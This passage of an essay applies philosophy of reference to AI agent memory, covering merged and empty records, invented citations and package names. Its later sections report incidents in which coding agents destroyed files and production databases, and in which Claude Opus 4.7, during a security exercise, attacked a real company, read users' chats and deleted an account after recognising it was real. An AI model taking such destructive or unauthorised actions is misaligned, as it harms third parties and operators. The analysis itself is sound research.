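Suppose a second Ana Ruiz joins the company in May as an accountant in Porto and writes to the agent about expense claims. The memory system finds an exact match for her name and adds her messages to the existing record, which now reads "Ana Ruiz, designer, accountant, Porto, owner of the Hartley contract, handles expense claims".

The system replaced "Lisbon" with "Porto" because it treated the contradiction as a change of address. This makes merged records hard to spot, since evidence of two people looks like an ordinary update about one. Zep keeps the facts it has marked as no longer valid, with their dates, so an evaluator can search for a city that switches back and forth as the two women write in turn.

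Philosophers disagree about what such a record refers to. The best-known example comes from Joseph Camp's book *Confusion* (2002). Fred keeps an ant colony that contains two big ants. He has never seen both at once and believes there is only one, which he names Charley. Camp argues that "Charley" refers to neither ant, so the thoughts Fred expresses with the name are neither true nor false.

Camp also denies that Fred's mistake is a false belief that the two ants are one. To believe that, Fred would need a separate way of thinking about each ant, but he has only one for both. The agent's record likewise contains no statement that the designer is the accountant, so nobody can repair the record by deleting such a statement. A mistaken `SAME_AS` edge, by contrast, is an explicit false statement of identity.

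On Evans's account, the record can still be about one of the women if she is the dominant source of its information. Evans held that facts spread across much of a person's life can outweigh many details about one part of it, and that the speaker's reason for taking an interest in the person also matters. If neither woman is dominant, the name refers to no one.

Hartry Field proposed in 1973 that a term can refer partially to two things. His example was Newton's word "mass", which did not distinguish between two quantities that later physicists separated, rest mass and relativistic mass. To evaluate a sentence on this view, we try each candidate in turn:

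- If the sentence comes out true for every candidate, it is true.
- If it comes out false for every candidate, it is false.
- Otherwise it is neither.

The table applies the three views to statements the agent might make from its record, assuming most of the information still comes from the designer.

| Statement about "Ana Ruiz" | Dominant source (the designer) | Partial reference to both | Reference to neither |
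| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She works for the company | True | True | Neither true nor false |
| She is an accountant | False | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| She is a designer and an accountant | False | False | Neither true nor false |
| She lives in Madrid | False | False | Neither true nor false |

If "she" partially refers to each of two women, one a designer and the other an accountant, then "She is a designer" and "She is an accountant" are neither true nor false, because each is true of only one woman. But "She is a designer and an accountant" is false, because neither woman has both jobs. An agent that combines two lines of a merged record can therefore infer a falsehood from lines with no truth value, even though it has drawn the inference correctly. Camp wanted to credit people like Fred with good reasoning in such cases, and he adapted a four-valued logic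 to assess their arguments without relying on ordinary truth and falsity.

Each view has problems. If the record refers to neither woman, "Ana Ruiz works for the company" isn't true, which is hard to accept when both women work there. The dominant-source view gives a definite answer, but one that can change as messages accumulate. Once enough of the record comes from the accountant, "She is an accountant" becomes true even if nobody has edited that line. This view also gives little guidance when the manager writes that Ana Ruiz is leaving. Even if the record is mostly about the designer, that is no reason to think she is the one leaving.

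Partial reference is probably the most useful view for an evaluator, because it separates the lines that are safe to rely on whichever woman someone means from the lines that depend on which woman is meant. But the evaluator can apply it only after discovering that the record describes two women, and by then splitting the record is usually better.

Recanati's work suggests how to split the record. According to Goodman, Recanati holds that a thinker is justified in combining the contents of a file if they all came through one channel of information, since a single channel usually leads to a single thing. A record that collects whatever arrives under a certain name lacks this justification. The evaluator can sort the record's lines by the account that sent the original messages. Zep allows this because its graph links each fact to the messages it came from. The evaluator has to delete any line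 that draws on both women's messages, such as a generated summary that describes "a designer who moved to Porto to work in accounts", because sorting can't assign it to either woman.

### What a matching name is worth

When a system merges records because the names match, it is betting that two different people rarely share a name. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way to calculate such bets in 1969. For each field that two records have in common, their method uses two probabilities:

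- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if both records are about the same person. It is below 1 because people make typing errors, move house and change jobs.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if the records are about different people.

A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) bits of evidence for a match, and each bit doubles the odds. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) bits, which is normally a negative number.

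Suppose a memory store covers several companies. It has a record of an Ana Ruiz, and a message arrives from an Ana Ruiz at the same company but in a different city.

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Ratio | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.95/0.001 = 950 | 9.9 |
| Employer | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9/0.05 = 18 | 4.2 |
| City | Disagrees | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 | −2.2 |
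| All three | | | | 3,800 | 11.9 |

The evidence multiplies the odds of a match by 3,800, which sounds conclusive. But suppose that before anyone compares the fields, the probability that the two are the same person is only 1 in 10,000, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. The new odds are

3,800 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.38,

and the probability of a match is 0.38/1.38, or about 0.28. The sender is probably someone else. It would take about 13.3 bits to make a match as likely as not.

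With the same starting odds, the matching name alone would give a probability of about 0.09, but Neo4j's rule gives the pair the maximum score and merges them. Neo4j warns that its thresholds are cut-offs, not probabilities. A rule based on exact names can also work well in a small store. If the starting probability were 1 in 100, the same three fields would give a probability of about 0.97. So a rule that has worked for a team of 20 may start to merge different people when the whole company adopts the agent. The value of 0.001 for *u* is also an average, so it is too low for a very common name and too high for a rare one.

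Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields are independent, both among pairs of records about the same person and among pairs about different people. Within each group, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more or less likely. Real fields often break this assumption. For example, people who work for the same company tend to live in the same city. In an extreme case, a system might also compare email domains and give them the same *m* and *u* as employers. The two Anas' domains would agree because their employers do, so this would be no new evidence, but the calculation would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the probability from 0.28 to 0.87.

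### How often agents mix things up

*DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine memory systems on invented conversations with ten sales representatives. Some companies in the conversations had similar names, such as Zephyron Cloud Solutions, with $5.1 billion in revenue, and Zephyron Cloud Systems, with $18 million. In 71 of the questions, a system had to answer about one company without using facts about a similarly named one. The best system answered 90% correctly. One system declined to answer most questions of every kind, and the other seven scored between 66% and 87%.

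Another 15 questions could have been about more than one company, and the right response was to ask which one the user meant. DISCERN, the researchers' own system, did so 80% of the time, and no other system exceeded 40%. DISCERN links records with similar names but never merges them, and it compares the candidates only when someone asks a question.

This is encouraging for linking, but 80% is only 12 of 15 questions, and DISCERN's built-in option to ask for clarification may explain part of its lead. On the 71 questions about keeping companies apart, it scored 82%, below some simpler systems. Keeping separate records evidently doesn't stop a model from mixing them up when it reads them. The example companies also have slightly different names, so the test is easier than telling apart two people both called Ana Ruiz.

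*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for a related error about people. In one example, the system stores an essay about Yuki Tanaka, who avoids shellfish because it gives her hives, and is then asked whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. It should answer that it has no information about Noah Brooks. All four systems did well. But when they retrieved more memories for each question, the model sometimes replied that it didn't remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits.

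Their benchmark isn't designed to count merged records, and its grader accepts a stored fact even if the system attached it to the wrong person. Another of its results is relevant to merging, though. Giving the memory systems a stronger language model did not improve accuracy on most tasks and sometimes lowered it. Both studies used models that are behind the current best, but a better model at question time can't recover a distinction already lost from the store.

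Agents that process video make similar mistakes. *Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (2026) tests models that take both images and text on very long recordings, and attributes 15.2–17.7% of their errors to confusing one instance with another and about half to missing evidence. These are percentages of errors, not of all answers, so they don't show how often a model confuses two people.

### The false summary about Ashley MacIsaac

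In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because an AI-generated summary in Google's search results falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac told reporters that the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). According to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), the summary had combined MacIsaac's information with the other man's criminal record.

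Google corrected the results and, according to MacIsaac, apologised, as did the First Nation. In February 2026 he sued Google for $1.5 million. According to 105.9 The Region (2026), he ended the suit with a notice filed on 29 July, so the court never ruled on whether Google was liable.

The articles concerned a man who shared only MacIsaac's last name, so a rule that required the full name to match would have kept the two men apart, but it would not have separated the two Anas. The organisers used the summary much as an office agent might use a record in its memory store, although the summary was not such a record. They looked up a name, found a single description, and cancelled the concert because of it.

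The case also shows a limit of the theories of confused reference. The summary's claim about convictions was plainly false, and it harmed MacIsaac because readers correctly understood it to be about him. If "Ashley MacIsaac" had referred partially to both men, the claim would have been neither true nor false, because it fitted only one of them. The natural explanation is that the summary used a name that already had a bearer, whereas Fred made up "Charley" for his own use. A label inside an agent's memory store can be confused in Fred's way. But if the agent uses the name in a message to someone who knows only the designer, that reader will take every line to be about her, including those that came from the accountant.

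## Checking whether a name has a bearer at all

In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune, introduced the name "Vulcan" for a planet between Mercury and the Sun, which he had inferred from irregularities in Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists, so "Vulcan" is an empty name, meaning a name with no bearer. Language models also produce empty names for people, articles and software. An agent that has stored such a name in its memory may treat it like any other name.

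### What someone thinks by using an empty name

Many philosophers who accept Kripke's picture hold that a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition a sentence expresses. In "Neptune is a planet", the name contributes Neptune itself, but "Vulcan" has no bearer to contribute. Yet the astronomers who used "Vulcan" seemed to understand each other, and "Vulcan does not exist" seems both meaningful and true.

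Frege could explain how we understand a name that has no bearer, because he held that a name can have a sense without a reference. A sentence about Odysseus still expresses a thought even if Odysseus never existed, but the thought is neither true nor false. This makes it hard to see how "Vulcan does not exist" could be true.

Russell's analysis avoids this problem by treating the name as a description. "Vulcan disturbs Mercury's orbit" becomes

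∃x [V(x) ∧ ∀y (V(y) → x = y) ∧ D(x)],

where V(x) means that x is a planet between Mercury and the Sun, and D(x) means that x disturbs Mercury's orbit. Nothing satisfies V, so the sentence is false, and "Vulcan does not exist" is true. But Sambrotta, in *Are Empty Names All the Same?*, objects that Le Verrier was trying to name a particular planet, not claiming that some planet or other met a condition. The description can also be satisfied by accident. As Savage points out in *Four Problems with Empty Names*, if a planet came to exist there in the future, we wouldn't say that Le Verrier had been right all along.

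David Braun keeps the idea that a name contributes only its bearer, and accepts that an empty name leaves a gap:

- "Neptune is a planet" expresses ⟨Neptune, being a planet⟩.
- "Vulcan is a planet" expresses ⟨ \_\_ , being a planet⟩.

People can believe a gappy proposition, and Braun counts simple ones like this as false. One difficulty is that "Sherlock Holmes is a planet" expresses the same gappy proposition. Since the two beliefs have the same content, Braun has to explain the difference between them by the way people hold them.

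Gareth Evans took the harsher view that someone who hallucinates a man and tries to think about "that man" has only the illusion of a singular thought, because there is nobody to think about. He made an exception for names introduced by a description, such as "Julius" for the inventor of the zip. People could understand "Julius" even if nobody had invented the zip. "Vulcan" may be another such name.

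In *Reference Without Referents* (2005), Mark Sainsbury holds that understanding a name requires grasping what it would take for something to be its bearer, whether or not the name has one. As Moldovan explains, a thought about Vulcan then contains an individual concept, which is a concept of one individual because of its causal history, not because of a description. Simple sentences with empty names are false on this view, so "Vulcan exists" is false and "Vulcan does not exist" is true.

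Suppose an agent's record contains the line "Ana Ruiz is in Lisbon", and the name in that record is empty. The views give different verdicts:

| View | What the line expresses | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frege | A thought whose name has a sense but no reference | Neither true nor false |
| Russell | Exactly one person fits the record's description of Ana, and that person is in Lisbon | True if someone happens to fit |
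| Braun | A proposition with a gap | False |
| Evans | No singular thought | Neither true nor false |
| Sainsbury | A thought with an individual concept that applies to nobody | False |

Russell's view is the worst guide for an evaluator, because under it a stranger who happens to fit the record can make the line true. Whether the evaluator marks the line false or neither true nor false matters less, except for negative statements. If "Ana Ruiz has an unpaid invoice" is false, "It is not the case that Ana Ruiz has an unpaid invoice" is true. An agent could therefore fill a report with true negative statements about someone who doesn't exist.

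### Aiming at an object that isn't there

These views mostly concern the content of a thought. Crane (2011), in *The Singularity of Singular Thought*, starts from the act of thinking. If my wallet is missing and I see a man leaving suspiciously, I may think "That man stole my wallet", aiming at one person. For Crane, a thought is singular if the thinker aims at one object in this way, even if the object doesn't exist. He reserves "refer" for relations to things that exist, so he says that Le Verrier's thoughts were about Vulcan but didn't refer to it.

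Opponents answer that a singular thought can't exist without its object, which makes it easy for them to say how such thoughts differ from general ones. Crane finds no reason to accept this dependence in the usual appeal to acquaintance. He borrows Jeshion's example of an adopted man who longs to meet his biological mother. The man has a particular woman in mind, although he has never perceived her or heard from anyone who knew her. But he is an effect of her life, so someone who accepts traces as a form of contact can say he has contact with her. Vulcan is a better example for Crane because it never existed and so left no traces.

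Crane's account explains what Moldovan calls a thought's fitness to refer, but not whether the thought succeeds in referring. Kent Bach has objected that mental files can't explain singular thought, because a file on Bigfoot works just like a file on a real individual. Moldovan doesn't count this against files, since he uses them to explain only fitness. Bach's observation still matters for testing agents, because a record on an invented customer can pass the same tests for tracking an individual as a record on a real one.

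### Mistaken names and fictional names

Le Verrier tried to refer to something and failed, whereas Conan Doyle wasn't trying to refer to anyone when he invented Sherlock Holmes. Kripke argued that even if a real detective had done everything in the stories, this wouldn't show that Doyle was writing about him, because the stories would need a historical connection to that man. Keith Donnellan described mistaken and fictional names in similar terms. If you trace the uses of an empty name back, you reach what he called a block, such as an error or an act of imagination, instead of a bearer.

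Savage agrees that names don't acquire bearers by accident, but thinks Kripke's argument goes too far, because it implies that no empty name could have had a bearer. Nathan Salmon's "Noman", a name for the person who would have developed if a certain sperm had fertilised a certain egg, is a counterexample. Savage proposes that a name carries information about how people introduced it. Authors mark fictional names as non-referring from the start, while people who name a supposed planet mark the name as an attempt to refer.

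Whether a name has a bearer is probably not part of the name's meaning, since a child can talk about Sherlock Holmes without knowing that he is fictional. But a memory store should keep this information. For example, a developer might fill a test database with invented customers and label them as test data. If someone copies their names into the live store without the label, the agent cannot tell from the records that these customers are fictional.

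### Invented people and publications

Models often use the same names for the people they invent. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models 30 prompts asking for a fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. Later Claude models used "Elena Vasquez" much less. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 6% of its answers and Opus 4.7 in 10%.

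The prompts asked for fiction, so the models had made no mistake. But people have listed the same names as real staff on websites, and put them on academic papers. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a research company whose supposed founder was called Elena Vasquez, and a false rumour on Facebook that quoted an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez". The founder and the director are separate fictional characters who share a name, since nothing suggests that whoever invented the director had the founder in mind.

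Some real people are named Elena Vasquez, so finding one proves little. Brzozowski and Chung looked for someone with the stated name who worked in the stated field at the stated institution, and found nobody in the cases they report. They admit that some of the names they treat as invented may belong to real researchers.

An identifier can have a bearer even if the names attached to it don't. On Zenodo, an open repository for research, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records attributed to two non-existent journals. The most frequent author name was "Elena Vasquez", which appeared on 77 papers. Each record had a genuine DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, but a DOI shows only that someone deposited the record, not that the author or journal exists.

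Invented citations are common enough to affect the sources people use to check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They measured the share of references they couldn't match to any known work, then subtracted the share from before language models were in wide use. They estimated that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method estimates the total but can't determine whether a particular reference is invented.

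One of their checks accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. This makes the estimate cautious, but the check can also pass an invented title that people have copied from one another. Aaron Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, and notes that such references are older than language models. If those citations all go back to one mistake, they are no better evidence that the paper exists than the first one alone. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of entries that exist only as citations.

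A failed search isn't conclusive either. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked citations from ten models against three databases and classified between 11.4% and 56.8% of each model's citations as invented. When Naser had another model search the web for a sample of 75 citations classified as invented, it found that 8 were real.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a citation refers to nothing or just misdescribes a real work. Naddaf and Quill report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a notice that a dental journal had cited him for a work he didn't recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. If the preprint was the citation's main source, Evans's account of names suggests that the citation refers to the preprint and misstates its title. If the model only combined his name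 with a plausible title, the citation has no bearer. A reader can't tell which happened by comparing the titles.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install much of their software as packages from public registries. A registry links each package name to whatever someone has uploaded under it, so it is easier to check whether a package exists than whether a person does. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions used names that were not in the registries. This share averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

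Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The model repeated the invented name all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never repeated it for 39%, so many invented names recur consistently. Asking the model whether a package is real helps somewhat. Three of the four models tested could distinguish real packages from invented ones with over 75% accuracy.

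Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the main test on five newer models, with 199,840 outputs. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and the open model did about as well as the commercial ones. The test didn't cover agents that look packages up, and all five models are behind the best current ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found invented packages in all eight models it tested, across four programming languages.

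Agreement between models is good evidence that a name has a bearer when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text can make the same ones. The check works well for citations. Naser found that when three or more models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. But all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that they may have learned from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far.

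Churilov's corrections to earlier versions of the study also show how a name can look empty when it isn't. The earlier list of names invented by all five models wrongly included 26 that came from correct code. A package can have one name in the registry and another in code. Python programs, for example, load the package PyYAML as `yaml`. Someone who looks up a name from code in a list of registry names may therefore find nothing. Other names on the list had belonged to packages that registries later removed. A search for current packages doesn't find these names either, but they are no more empty than the name of someone who has died.

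An invented package name usually causes a harmless error because there is nothing to install. But if an attacker registers a name that models often invent and uploads harmful code under it, a later request to install the package will succeed and run that code. Spracklen and colleagues therefore warn that a package's presence in a registry doesn't make it trustworthy. Churilov found that people registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and that at least one of these packages carried malware. Some of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names.

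The install command works like the description "whatever is registered under this name", so it picks out the new package as soon as there is one. The model's earlier statement that the package "reads calendar files" wasn't about the attacker's upload, which didn't exist yet. An evaluator who looks the name up a month later will find a package and may wrongly conclude that the model had meant that one. To avoid this error, Churilov compared each package's date with the time the model produced its name.

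### Several agents and one client who doesn't exist

An invented name can also spread through a team of agents. Suppose a sales agent summarises a call and mentions a new client, Pellworth, that nobody on the call discussed. A second agent notes that Pellworth prefers Tuesdays, a third estimates its budget, and a fourth drafts a contract for it. Pellworth does not exist, so the four agents have no client in common, even though they all seem to be dealing with the same one.

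Peter Geach introduced this puzzle in *Intentional Identity* (1967). In his example, Hob thinks a witch has blighted Bob's mare. Nob wonders whether the same witch killed Cob's sow. There are no witches, yet both reports can be true together. The two obvious ways to write them out both fail:

- ∃x (x is a witch ∧ Hob thinks that x blighted the mare ∧ Nob wonders whether x killed the sow)
- Hob thinks that ∃x (x is a witch ∧ x blighted the mare) ∧ Nob wonders whether x killed the sow

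The upper formula requires a real witch. In the lower one, the last *x* is outside the scope of "∃x", so nothing connects Nob's witch to Hob's.

Nob may be wondering about "the witch who blighted Bob's mare", an idea that *Intensional Anaphora* (2026) develops for cases in which Hob and Nob both believe there is such a witch. But Nob may never have heard of Hob or Bob. It can be enough that he and Hob read the same false newspaper story about a witch. The paper observes that this fails if the story mentions several witches, because nothing then makes Nob's witch the same as Hob's.

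Nathan Salmon's solution is that both men can think about a mythical witch, an abstract object that false belief brings into existence. *Salmon on Hob and Nob* argues that Salmon's analysis of the sentence is wrong even if such objects exist, and *Which witch is which?* (2018) opposes using mythical or non-existent objects to explain what such beliefs have in common. Salmon's view would also be of little help to the sales team, because its members could all be thinking about one mythical client and the evaluator would still have to find out whether there is a real one.

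The newspaper version suggests a more useful answer, that the agents' notes concern the same supposed client because they all derive from the sales agent's summary. If two agents had independently invented an expert called Elena Vasquez, their notes would share a name but not a source, and a memory system that merged them would be combining two fictions. If the summary had mentioned two new clients, later notes about "the new client" might not concern either one in particular.

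The evaluator should therefore count independent sources, not notes. Four agents that agree about Pellworth but all rely on the same summary provide only one piece of evidence, or none if nothing on the call supports the summary.

The evaluator also needs a way to discuss Pellworth and record what the agents believe about it without adding it to the company's list of clients. An entry such as "Pellworth, according to the sales agent's summary" makes this possible. It is an example of what François Recanati calls an indexed file, a file that stands for another thinker's file. *Empty Singular Terms in the Mental-File Framework* applies this idea to empty names.

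### A record of Ana Ruiz when nobody bears the name

Suppose "Ana Ruiz" entered the office agent's memory through a faulty summary. Marta wrote to the agent about a logo, a visitor asked it about meeting rooms in Lisbon, and a lawyer asked it about the Hartley contract. When the conversation filled the context window, the model summarised it and attributed all three messages to "Ana Ruiz", a name that appears in none of them. The memory system then created the record "Ana Ruiz, designer, Lisbon, owner of the Hartley contract". Ben, who had no part in the conversation, happens to fit all three descriptions.

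| Check | Result | What the evaluator learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the directory for the exact name | Nobody | She may be invented, work elsewhere or have left |
| Search for similar names | An Anna Ruis in accounts | Someone has a similar name |
| Search for the designer in Lisbon who owns the Hartley contract | Ben | Someone fits |
| Search the web for the name | The novelist Ana Ruiz | Someone has the same name |
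| Ask other agents that use the store | They all confirm the record | They have read it |
| Find the earliest use of the name | The summary | The name came from the model |
| Ask the people who wrote the original messages | None of them knows her | No independent source supports the record |

Only the last two checks give strong evidence that the name is empty. The search by description would find Ben whether or not there was an Ana, so it gives no evidence either way. Internal signs that a model recognises a name, like those Ferrando and colleagues found, may only reflect what the model learned about the novelist.

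The directory search is useful but weaker than it looks. Suppose that one in 20 names in the store is empty, and that the directory omits one in ten of the real people the agent deals with. The odds that the name is empty start at 1 to 19. A search that finds nobody is certain if the name is empty (ignoring chance namesakes) and has a probability of 0.1 if it isn't, so the odds become

1/19 × 1/0.1 ≈ 0.53,

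which is a probability of about 0.34. Now suppose that a real person's name would make its first appearance in a summary only once in 50 cases. Finding that this is where "Ana Ruiz" first appears multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the probability to about 0.96. The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, and that the company has kept the original messages. If it kept only the summary, the evaluator can't tell an invented Ana from a freelancer whose emails are gone.

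The evaluator should trace the descriptions as well as the name. If all three messages had come from Ben, there would be a good case that the record was about him and only needed the right name. But they came from three people, so renaming the record "Ben" would produce an accurate description by luck and leave Marta's request for a logo in his file. It is better to delete the record, file each request under the person who made it, and correct the summary so that the memory system doesn't create "Ana Ruiz" again.

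If nobody does this, the name may acquire a bearer later, as an invented package name can. Suppose a real Ana Ruiz joins the company in September. A memory system that matches exact names will add her first message to the existing record, and the agent will treat her as the owner of the Hartley contract. A directory search will then find her, and the record will seem to have been about her from the start.

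## Following a mistaken or empty reference into plans and actions

An agent can keep a confused or empty record for months without harming anyone. The danger grows when the agent uses the record to plan, because a plan combines a goal about someone with beliefs about that person and leads to an action on a particular account, file or company.

### Why a plan needs the same object throughout

Suppose the manager asks the office agent to revoke Ana Ruiz's access. If *a* stands for Ana, the agent can work out what to do like this:

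- Goal: *a* has no access.
- Belief: *a*'s only account is 4471.
- Action: close account 4471.

This works because *a* occurs in both the goal and the belief. If the account number is in a second record for Ana, the agent has no reason to close the account, just as Thales had no reason to go into the garden.

A plan based on a single record relies on what the philosopher John Campbell calls trading on identity, which means drawing a conclusion that depends on two thoughts being about the same thing, without a premise saying that they are. When a record merges information about two things, it contains no false statement that they are identical, so an evaluator won't find one in a plan based on that record either.

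A description can also connect a goal to a belief. "The Hartley owner should have no access" and "the Hartley owner's only account is 4471" lead to the same action, as long as the contract hasn't changed hands in between. But tools act on particular accounts, so a plan with a descriptive goal has to settle on one, just as someone who wants any sloop still has to buy a particular one. If the agent looks up the owner on Monday and keeps the account number, it will act on that account on Friday even if the contract has a new owner. If it repeats the lookup on Friday, it will act on the new owner's account.

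A description is often enough for a one-step job. Singular attitudes matter more when a plan takes time, because the agent may have to try again with the same person or undo what it did. If the manager cancels the request, the agent should restore access for the person whose account it closed, even if someone else now owns the contract.

### How each failure affects a plan

Most plans also need a rule for when to stop and a test of success. Suppose the agent's plan for Ana's departure is to close her accounts, write to her each week until she returns her laptop, and then search for open accounts in her name. If it finds none, it reports success.

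| Failure | Steps | Stopping rule | Test of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty name | The agent finds nobody, or widens its search and finds a stranger | Nobody returns the laptop, so the reminders continue | Passes, because there are no accounts to find |
| Wrong bearer | Every step affects the wrong person | The wrong person's laptop ends the reminders | Passes if it repeats the lookup that caused the mistake |
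| Merged record | Some steps affect one woman and some the other | Either woman's laptop ends the reminders | Fails until both women have lost their accounts |
| Description that comes to fit someone else | Early steps affect Ana and later ones Marta | Marta's laptop ends the reminders | Depends on who fits the description that day |

The test of success passes for an empty name because of its logical form. "All Ana's accounts are closed" amounts to

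∀x (x is an account of Ana's → x is closed),

which is true if there are no such accounts. The agent can therefore report that it has removed all the access of a person who never existed. The rule about the laptop has the opposite defect, since it waits for somebody to do something.

When the agent has picked the wrong bearer of a name, the test can pass because it repeats the original mistake. Suppose the manager meant the Ana in Lisbon, but the agent closes the account of the Ana in Porto. The agent then reruns the same directory search, finds no open account, and reports success, while the Lisbon Ana can still log in.

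A descriptive goal can also go wrong because the agent's own action changes who fits the description. Suppose the instruction is to keep going until the Hartley owner has no access. The agent closes Ana's account, and the company gives the Hartley contract to Marta so that somebody can work on it. Marta is now the Hartley owner and has access, so the agent closes her account too. Each step follows correctly from the instruction, and the agent could go on to close every account in the department.

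In a case from July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had destroyed his files while moving them to a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent reportedly went on as if the folder existed. Slashdot explains that each file the agent moved then took the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous one, so only the last file survived. The folder's name was an empty name at first, but the first move made it the name of a file. After that, a check for whether anything existed under that name would have passed.

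### When "the duplicates" became the live system

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how an agent deleted the wrong systems in February 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file.

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without the state file. Terraform therefore treated his existing systems as absent and began to create them again.
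2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. The agent began removing them with other tools.
3. He copied an archive from his old computer so that the agent could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with an older one, which listed the live systems of an online course platform.
4. The agent decided that it would be cleaner to have Terraform destroy the resources, since Terraform had created them.

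The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

Terraform's destroy command works like the description "everything on the current list". The agent's goal was to remove the duplicates, but by the time it ran the command, that description fitted the live platform. The agent's reason for using the command could not have revealed the mistake, because Terraform had created both the duplicates and the live platform. The command also finished normally, so Grigorev still believed that only duplicates had been deleted until he checked the course platform and found it down.

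Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev says the command could reach the live platform only because the agent had switched lists. He blames himself for letting the agent run such commands without reviewing them. He also says Claude had advised him at the start to keep his two projects separate, but he didn't because sharing saved a few dollars a month.

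In April 2026 an agent running Claude wiped the live database of a startup called PocketOS. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, an error in staging, the copy of a system developers use for testing, reached production storage because the agent's credentials worked in both. The backups were on the same storage volume, so the deletion removed them too.

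### A fictional company and a real one with its name

In the most serious documented case, a shared name led an agent to attack a real company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed this incident and two others. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, designed the scenarios. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

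In one scenario, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the most aggressive of the four runs. Claude spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. Over the next 150 or so actions, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read users' chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

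In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly by Claude's false assumptions that everything it could reach belonged to the exercise and, for most of the time, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. But this explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well. Anthropic reported in the same post that the model eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs and didn't stop in any of them.

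In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and assumed the company was in scope because it had the target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. The model almost never questioned or tested this assumption. Both explanations come from Anthropic, which built the model, but METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

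### What changed the model's behaviour

To find out what Opus 4.7 had believed, researchers interrupted copies of the transcript during the attack and asked the model questions. It answered that it was dealing with a real operating company 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. Asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers asked it to divide its confidence among three possibilities, the average answers were:

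- 47% for a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers
- 27% for a system built for the exercise
- 25% for a real company that had nothing to do with the exercise

When they then asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were unauthorised. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the exchange that Anthropic published, they also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission, which strongly suggests the answer.

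Resampling depends less on the model's self-reports. The researchers edited what the model had read, reran the model from that point, and counted how often it still acted against the real company.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
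| A notice from the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

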